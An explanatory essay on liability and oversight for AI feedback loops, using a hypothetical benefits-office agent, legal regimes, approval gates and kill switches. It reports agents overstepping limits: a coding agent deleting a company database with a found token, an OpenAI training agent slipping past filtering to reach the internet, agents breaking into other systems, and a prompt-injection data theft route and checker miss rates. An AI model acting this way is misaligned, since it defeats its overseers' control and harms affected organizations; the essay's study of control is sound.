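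Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months. An agency that kept its logs for exactly six months would no longer have those from January when an inquiry opened in December.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028. Providers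 and deployers already have a lighter duty to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

A breach of the AI Act can lead to a fine, but a fine does not repay the cleaner. Compensation for defective products comes under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Several of its provisions suit loops:

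- Software counts as a product, and a court judging whether it is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale.
- The manufacturer remains liable for defects that come from updates under its control.
- A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- Several liable companies are jointly and severally liable, and a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes because a third party also contributed.

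The vendor therefore could not reduce its liability by blaming the caseworker. It might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. The directive generally allows this defence, but researchers had been publishing on such loops since at least 2017.

Even so, the cleaner would probably recover nothing under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss such as the cleaner's 100. If the accusation had caused diagnosed depression, the cleaner could claim for that, but national law would determine whether the lost payments could be recovered too.

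### Singapore and the United States

Singapore has used guidance instead of new liability rules. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records an update on 20 May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: limiting risks at the outset, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping end users act responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents from outside companies, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The agency would therefore remain accountable for its agent even though a vendor built it. How the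 agency and the vendor should divide the 100 is a question for private law. The law firm Jones Walker reports that a separate paper from the Infocomm Media Development Authority sets out that question without prescribing an answer.

The clearest official statement in the United States came from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. He spoke in Austin in September 2026, after several AI companies had disclosed that their agents broke into other organizations' systems, and refused to treat agents as independent actors. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." Ferguson also said audit trails showed agents doing what people had told them to do.

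The hammer comparison works when one person gives one tool an order. In the benefits office, the caseworker uses the tool, but the vendor changes it every month, partly by copying how she used it. Ferguson himself seems to have taken a more careful view as a commissioner in 2024, when he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, he argued that a provider is not liable just because customers could misuse its product, unless it knows or has reason to know that they will. A vendor that had seen a tribunal overturn thirty accusations might well have reason to know.

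Brinsa stresses that Ferguson's remarks are not law and describes an incident that complicates them. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database in about nine seconds. The agent broke its written safety rules but stayed within the access it had. Asking only who gave the order would miss whoever left the token where the agent could find it.

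American hacking law poses a different difficulty because it requires intentional access. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports law professor Paul Ohm's Senate testimony that such laws do not extend easily to agents. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes two proposals from October 2026 that would add liability for developers. A Senate bill would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft House bill would make them strictly liable, meaning responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

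Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI itself caused the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that another party was at fault, so the agency and the vendor could still blame each other.

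### Contracts and dog owners

Many companies have already assigned responsibility for their agents by contract. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, as of February 2026. The documents commonly give users rights in the output and make them responsible for checking it and for its consequences. GitHub's terms for Copilot require users to ensure that its suggestions break no law. Anthropic's consumer terms make use of the system, including actions it takes, "solely at your own risk" and cap the company's liability at $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater. Cursor, Replit and JetBrains require users to cover certain claims against the company.

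Treude concludes that the documents treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did by itself. This made more sense for a tool that finished a programmer's line of code than it does for an agent that plans and carries out many steps. The documents do not divide responsibility across a session of prompts, tool calls and edits. Some of them also permit a feedback loop. OpenAI's terms, for example, let the company use content to develop its services while requiring users to evaluate the output for accuracy. A user's uncorrected mistake could therefore help shape a later model whose output other users have to check.

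Suppose the benefits vendor had a broad clause of this kind and the cleaner collected 100 from the vendor under joint and several liability. Without the clause, the vendor could recover 60 from the agency. With it, the vendor could demand all 100 and pay nothing for its own 40% of the fault. But the clause would not bind the cleaner. PYMNTS quotes a law firm's warning that such contracts do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may scrutinise them when the party disclaiming responsibility designed or controlled the agent. A German court went further in June 2026, holding Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejecting the defence that users can check for themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

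In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) makes a more theoretical argument for putting responsibility on the user. Burgess holds that whoever accepts an output is responsible for accepting it, so responsibility lies downstream, ultimately with the agent's owner and the end user who chose the service. But a loop has no furthest point downstream. The caseworker accepts the vendor's scores, and the vendor accepts the caseworker's findings, which it could have declined to train on. Applied consistently, the principle makes each of them responsible for what they accepted.

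In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock proposes making liability depend on how dangerous an agent is and how "domesticated" it is, meaning how much a responsible party controls it.

| Type | Clear owner? | Danger | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Yes | Low | An airline's chatbot offers a discount the airline does not want to honour |
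| Pitbull | Yes | High | A military AI system |
| Fox | No | Low | A coding agent spreads false rumours about someone who rejected its code |
| Wolf | No | High | An agent empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

The coding tools' terms make the user responsible in all four cases. Under Weinstock's scheme, there is sometimes nobody to sue, and the focus is on preventing such cases. For instance, a bank's website could refuse any agent without something like a dog collar to identify its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy.

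The scheme is better at separating owned agents from ownerless ones than at choosing between two owners. The benefits agent is a pitbull because it can stop a person's income, but it is less clear whether its owner is the agency that keeps it or the vendor that retrains it every month. British law on automated vehicles handles a similar choice by assigning responsibility according to who has control. *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, from the European think tank interface, describes how responsibility under that law shifts from the driver to the manufacturer and software developer as the vehicle takes over the driving. Under that approach, greater autonomy is a reason to ask less of the user, whereas the coding tools' terms treat it as a reason to ask more.

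### When a named owner has power

An organization can also name one person to answer for a loop. Suppose the agency puts the caseworker's name on every accusation as its "responsible officer" but gives her no extra time, no information about where the agent's examples come from and no right to refuse an update. When a tribunal overturns an accusation, the agency can name her as the person responsible, and she becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a process she had little control over.

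Suppose the agency names a deputy director instead. She receives the tribunal's rulings and a monthly comparison between the caseworkers' findings and those of investigators who never see the scores. She can reject an update, suspend the agent or relax the clearance target, and her own performance review does not depend on how many claims the office closes. If the scores drift for a year, she will find it hard to claim that she could not have known or could not have acted. Her appointment means that someone in the loop can meet the conditions for blame, when otherwise perhaps nobody could.

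The agency can tell the two kinds of appointment apart before any harm occurs. It can take a plausible failure, such as a rise in false accusations against people with several employers, and ask when the named person would learn of it and what she could do that week. If she could only work faster or resign, the agency should give her more power or name somebody else. The AI Act also requires that overseers have authority and support, though an agency could nominally comply by writing a job description.

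Naming a real owner can still draw attention away from others. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people blamed a user less once the story included more parties, and naming a deputy director as the loop's owner could likewise lead people to blame the vendor less. Her appointment doesn't excuse the engineer who chose the examples or the agency head who approved them, because blame has no fixed total.

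Her authority also covers only her own organization unless the contract extends it. The agency would have to negotiate the right to see where the vendor's examples come from and to keep the previous version of the agent when an update looks wrong. If the agency and the vendor each named an owner only for their own half of the loop, neither owner would be responsible for checking the caseworkers' findings that pass from one to the other every month.

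## Limiting how far a loop runs without human decision

Suppose the contract gives the deputy director authority over the whole loop, including what passes between the office and the vendor. She still has to choose what to change. In the worked example, where 1 point of the agent's error originates with the agent and the loop adds the rest, some changes would remove much more error than others.

| Change | Agent's error | Caseworkers' error |
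|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 2.22 |
| The vendor stops updating after the error has returned three times | 2.31 | 1.85 |
| The caseworkers rely on the scores half as much | 1.47 | 0.59 |
| The vendor stops learning from the caseworkers | 1 | 0.8 |
| The caseworkers stop relying on the scores | 1 | 0 |

Stopping after three returns removes only about a quarter of the 1.78 points the loop adds to the agent's error, because most of the growth has happened by then. A limit on rounds matters more when the loop gain is higher. With a loop gain of 1, the error would grow by one point per return, and stopping after three would hold it at 4. In the simulated conversations about paranoia, where the loop gain was about 0.17, the same limit would remove about half a percent of what the loop added.

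The caseworkers' error is what harms claimants. Halving the caseworkers' reliance on the score reduces that error to 0.59, while cutting the vendor's link completely reduces it only to 0.8. The vendor's link may still be easier to change, because a contract can forbid an update, whereas caseworkers can't simply be instructed to halve their reliance on a score.

### Keeping people's judgement separate from the agent's

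The easiest way to reduce a caseworker's reliance on the score is to have her record her own judgement before she sees it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people as one of three designs meant to make them think before accepting an AI system's advice. Taken together, the three designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than simply showing the advice and an explanation did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

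In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Answering first therefore weakens the influence of good advice as well as bad, so in an office with an accurate agent, it would make reviewers more independent but lead to more mistakes.

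The radiologists were professionals, but many experiments of this kind use online workers, whose main motive may be the fee. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 such studies. Of the 88 that described the elements of their pay, 41 mentioned no bonus. Someone who earns the same for a careless answer, and whose answer harms nobody, may defer to an AI system more readily than a caseworker would. But the caseworker has a daily quota, which pushes her to defer more.

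Answering first also does little to prevent gradual drift. In Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment, participants always answered first, yet by the last block their rate of "more sad" answers had moved about three-quarters of the way to the network's. Answering first keeps today's score from influencing a caseworker's initial judgment of a claimant, but the hundreds of scores the caseworker saw in earlier months can still influence it.

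Unless a reviewer records her judgement of each file before seeing its score, an inquiry cannot observe how she judged it without the score. If she suspects fraud in 12 of 100 files before seeing the scores and in 30 afterwards, the scores changed at least 18 of her judgements. The comparison is imperfect because people who have committed to an answer may be slower to abandon it.

To detect drift in her first answers, the office needs cases that the agent had no part in. Each month it could draw claims at random and give them to investigators who never see a score. After they settle the claims, the agent scores copies, and the caseworkers judge a few without seeing the scores. The sample has to be fairly large. If the agent wrongly flags 5% of honest claims in January and 10% in June, the office should expect two or three wrong flags among 50 honest claims in January and five in June. But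 even at a 5% rate, five or more would occur by chance about one time in ten. With 400 claims, the expected numbers are 20 and 40, which are hard to confuse. At forty minutes each, 400 claims take about 270 hours of work a month. Checking once a quarter would cut the work by two-thirds, but three updates would go out between checks.

The evidence for this measure comes mainly from models, such as the policing simulations in which residents' reports partly corrected the error. A sample also has no effect until somebody acts on it. If the vendor used the results to remove half of the agent's previous error at each update, the agent's error would settle at 1.16 instead of 2.78. The investigators must also be independent. If the office recruits them from among its most experienced caseworkers, their judgments may already have drifted too.

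The vendor could also keep the caseworkers' findings out of training until an independent auditor has approved them. OpenAI proposed a roughly similar requirement for its own models in its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines propose requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Continued learning would then depend on an argument for its safety, but the developer would make that argument rather than an independent auditor.

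If the vendor freezes the agent after April, its error stays at 2.31 for as long as the office uses it. To reduce the error to 1, the vendor would have to retrain the agent on independent cases or restore the January version. A frozen agent also misses new kinds of fraud, so leaving the audit unfinished for a year would not be cautious.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Even an agent with no inherited error will be wrong about some claimants, and how much harm it does depends on what it has permission to do. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that sorts actions largely by how easily someone could undo them. Anthropic says the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to an automated checker.

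The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. This is the same precaution as hiding the score from the caseworker. In tests, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent.

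The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that such a checker is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of paid testers. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. In his example, the instructions in an outside software package tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking command that steals data. A checker that judges commands one at a time may miss this, but an agent with no access to the data can't leak it. However, the agent also can't do any work that needs the data, so a records agent with no access to payslips would be of no use.

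Backups make an action reversible only if the agent can't also reach them. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same access exposed both the main data and the recovery data, and adds that a warning in the agent's instructions doesn't reduce its access. She also recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time. A year of accurate summaries would then not justify letting the benefits agent stop payments. However much authority the agent gains, she would always require a minimum level of human approval.

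Requiring approval limits an agent only if a refusal prevents the action. Jarmak separates reviews that can only record a rejection from those that can block execution. An office can find out which kind of review it has by refusing a harmless test letter and seeing whether the letter goes out. Approvals that can block execution also lower what Tibebu and Shemtaga call executive autonomy, so they would help even under the assumptions of a proof that oversight is useless while autonomy stays the same.

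Only a few of an agent's steps may need a person's approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by customers' agents and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, if only irreversible actions needed approval, a person supervising an agent that takes 500 actions a day would have to approve about four. This should reduce approval fatigue, but Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so the person also needs something they can readily judge, such as a plan.

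The 0.8% figure may not hold outside programming. Anthropic had its own model classify the actions, could not see their later effects, and drew nearly half of the sample from software engineering. A programmer can restore a deleted file exactly as it was, but many actions that look reversible in a database have lasting effects on people. If the benefits office stops the cleaner's payments in January and repays them in June, its accounts will balance, but the cleaner may have lost a flat in the meantime.

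Limits on rounds or spending are useful because they work even when nobody knows the size of the error. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the process if there is no user to ask. The benefits office could limit the number of accusations instead. If a false accusation costs a claimant 100 and the office permits 50 accusations a month, the loop can't cost claimants more than 5,000 a month, even if every accusation is false. The limit would also let some real fraud through in a month with more than 50 fraudulent claims, and somebody would have to decide which cases not to pursue.

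### Stopping the loop

Financial markets have long used automatic stops. American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, do so again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The halts don't require anyone to work out who caused the fall or whether it is justified. Exchanges publish the thresholds in advance, so every trader can see how close the index is to a halt.

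The effect of a trading halt depends heavily on its threshold. The market-wide halts in force in May 2010 required a fall of at least 10%, so the Flash Crash, a fall of about 9%, did not trigger them. The five-second pause that preceded the recovery came from a narrower rule, which stopped trading in a single futures contract when the next orders would have pushed its price outside a set range. This rule applied to the market in which the algorithm and the high-frequency traders were reacting to each other.

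A halt can also become part of a loop. In January 2016, China introduced trading halts triggered by market falls of 5% and 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the scheme. One explanation is that traders rushed to sell before an approaching halt, which brought it closer. The thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, so when trading resumed after the short halt at 5%, the market could fall only slightly further before triggering the long one at 7%.

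AI companies are now building their own stops, and an incident at OpenAI shows why. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

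OpenAI described its new safeguards in November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* and in OpenAI's *Control Room*, which is also the name of a central system that tracks jobs using its research models. Control Room halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. Monitoring models examine another model's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job themselves.
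2. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. When the job next requests output from the model, the software checks whether it still has permission and refuses.
4. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until service returns.

Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time before checking them again. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. September's automatic stop missed this failure.

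The 35 seconds are counted only from when someone or something decides to stop the job. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if its safety and research teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If an alert again took 12 minutes and staff used the full 30, the agent would run for about 43 minutes, with the 35 seconds a tiny part of the total. That is still much better than the two hours and 42 minutes in September. The 30-minute rule may be the more important change, because a flagged run now stops unless somebody can justify letting it continue, whereas the September run continued until somebody managed to stop it.

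Deciding when to intervene is easier for a trading halt than for Control Room because a price is public and simple to measure. OpenAI's monitors have to recognise misconduct in a model's reasoning and actions, and they can miss it. The benefits office has no equivalent of a 7% price fall to show that it is accusing honest people, and a month of wrong accusations looks productive to its manager. It would have to create a number to watch, most obviously the rate of wrong flags in the sample of untouched claims. The office's main difficulty is noticing the problem, since its loop runs once a month and it could take a whole day to stop and lose almost nothing.

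American lawmakers disagree about who should be able to order a halt. Stan describes a House bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system, and a Senate bill that would leave that decision to the companies. California's governor has told officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. The checks are sensible because an automatic stop has already failed. Experts doubt that a switch is enough, because large models run in data centres around the world and a company may not control all of them.

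A company can stop its own system faster than a government can, but loses money by doing so. The benefits office has the same conflict on a smaller scale. The manager knows the caseload best but has a quota to meet, and the vendor would have to admit a fault in its product. The deputy director is a better choice because she has no such quota. Besides the tribunal's rulings and the monthly sample results, she would need to see the number of flags over time and the date of every update. Hu and colleagues argue, conversely, that provenance records without any power to intervene are only a forensic tool.

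She also has to know what happens to people while the loop is stopped. A refusal by Control Room delays a research job, but if the benefits office switches off its agent and no claim can proceed without a score, thousands of honest claimants wait for their money. The safe state for the office is therefore to keep paying claims while the agent is off.

### What tight limits cost

Limiting how far a loop runs without a human decision slows the work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* calls human review of every command the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, and reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic also reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, users in that mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. The company has an interest in these figures, and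 early adopters may have been more productive anyway, but constant interruption probably slows work even if the figures overstate the effect.

Limits on autonomy also prevent useful work that an agent could do. In Claude Code, the median stretch of uninterrupted work was about 45 seconds in early 2026, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models would explain both changes, so these figures don't show that fewer interventions caused the higher success rate.

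The most serious objection to tight limits is that they can reduce oversight. People who have to approve everything stop reading the requests, or they arrange not to be asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for shell commands, many of them broad enough to allow almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A looser limit that those users could tolerate would have protected them better.

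Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently. New users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an agent that works for longer also gives people more to interrupt, and users who disliked the tool may have left before their 750th session.

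The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops more often than people interrupt it. These pauses take little effort and don't require the user to watch the agent, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may not come at the right moments.

Neither a human interrupting the agent nor the agent stopping to ask would have helped the cleaner much. A programmer interrupts when the code visibly fails, but a false accusation looks like any other file on the caseworker's screen. An agent that has learned from a year of confirmed cases may flag a claimant with three employers with high confidence, and so not stop to ask. The case for loose limits is strong where mistakes show quickly and someone can undo them. In the benefits office, mistakes surface months later in a tribunal, and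 only if the claimant appeals.

### The measures in the benefits office

The deputy director could combine the measures as follows. Each supplies something that an inquiry into who was responsible would otherwise lack.

| What the office does | What it restores |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers record a judgement before seeing the score | Causal contribution, since an inquiry can tell what the score changed |
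| Investigators settle 400 claims a month without scores | Knowledge, for the deputy director and the vendor |
| The vendor trains only on findings that an auditor has passed | Control over the drift, for the vendor and the deputy director |
| The agent can flag claims but can't stop payments or send letters | Control over each accusation, for the caseworker |
| A caseworker has forty minutes before approving an accusation | Knowledge and control, for the caseworker |
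| Payments continue until the claimant has had time to reply | Control over the harm, because the office can withdraw a mistake before anyone loses money |
| New accusations stop when the sample shows too many wrong flags | Control over the whole loop, for the deputy director |

The monthly sample should come first, because several of the other measures depend on it. Without it, the auditor has nothing to compare the findings with, and the deputy director can't choose when to stop. Suppose she halts accusations whenever the agent wrongly flags 30 or more of 400 honest claims. If the true rate of wrong flags is still 5%, this rule will halt accusations by chance about one month in fifty. If the rate has doubled to 10%, the rule will catch the change about 96% of the time. A lower threshold would catch smaller changes but cause more false alarms, and after a few of those somebody would probably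 ask her to raise it.

A proper check takes forty minutes, so a caseworker who now handles forty files in four hours could check only six in that time. The office would have to hire more people, accuse fewer claimants or accept that some fraud goes unpunished. If it keeps its current staff, it should pick some of the six files at random, regardless of score. Otherwise the caseworkers will see only people the agent has flagged, which is how their standards drifted before.

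Continuing the payments costs money too, since some people who are cheating will collect for a few more weeks. The office can try to recover an overpayment, but it can't undo the harm to a claimant who went weeks without money for rent. Continuing the payments would probably have helped the cleaner more than any improvement in the scores. The office would have written to ask about the three employers, and the cleaner would have sent the payslips without losing any payments.

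These measures also leave the caseworker with fewer excuses. Until now she could blame the six-minute target and, by December, a year of scores. She will have very little excuse for confirming the flag without phoning anyone once she has forty minutes for the file, her own judgement is on record, and she is compared each month with colleagues who never see the scores.
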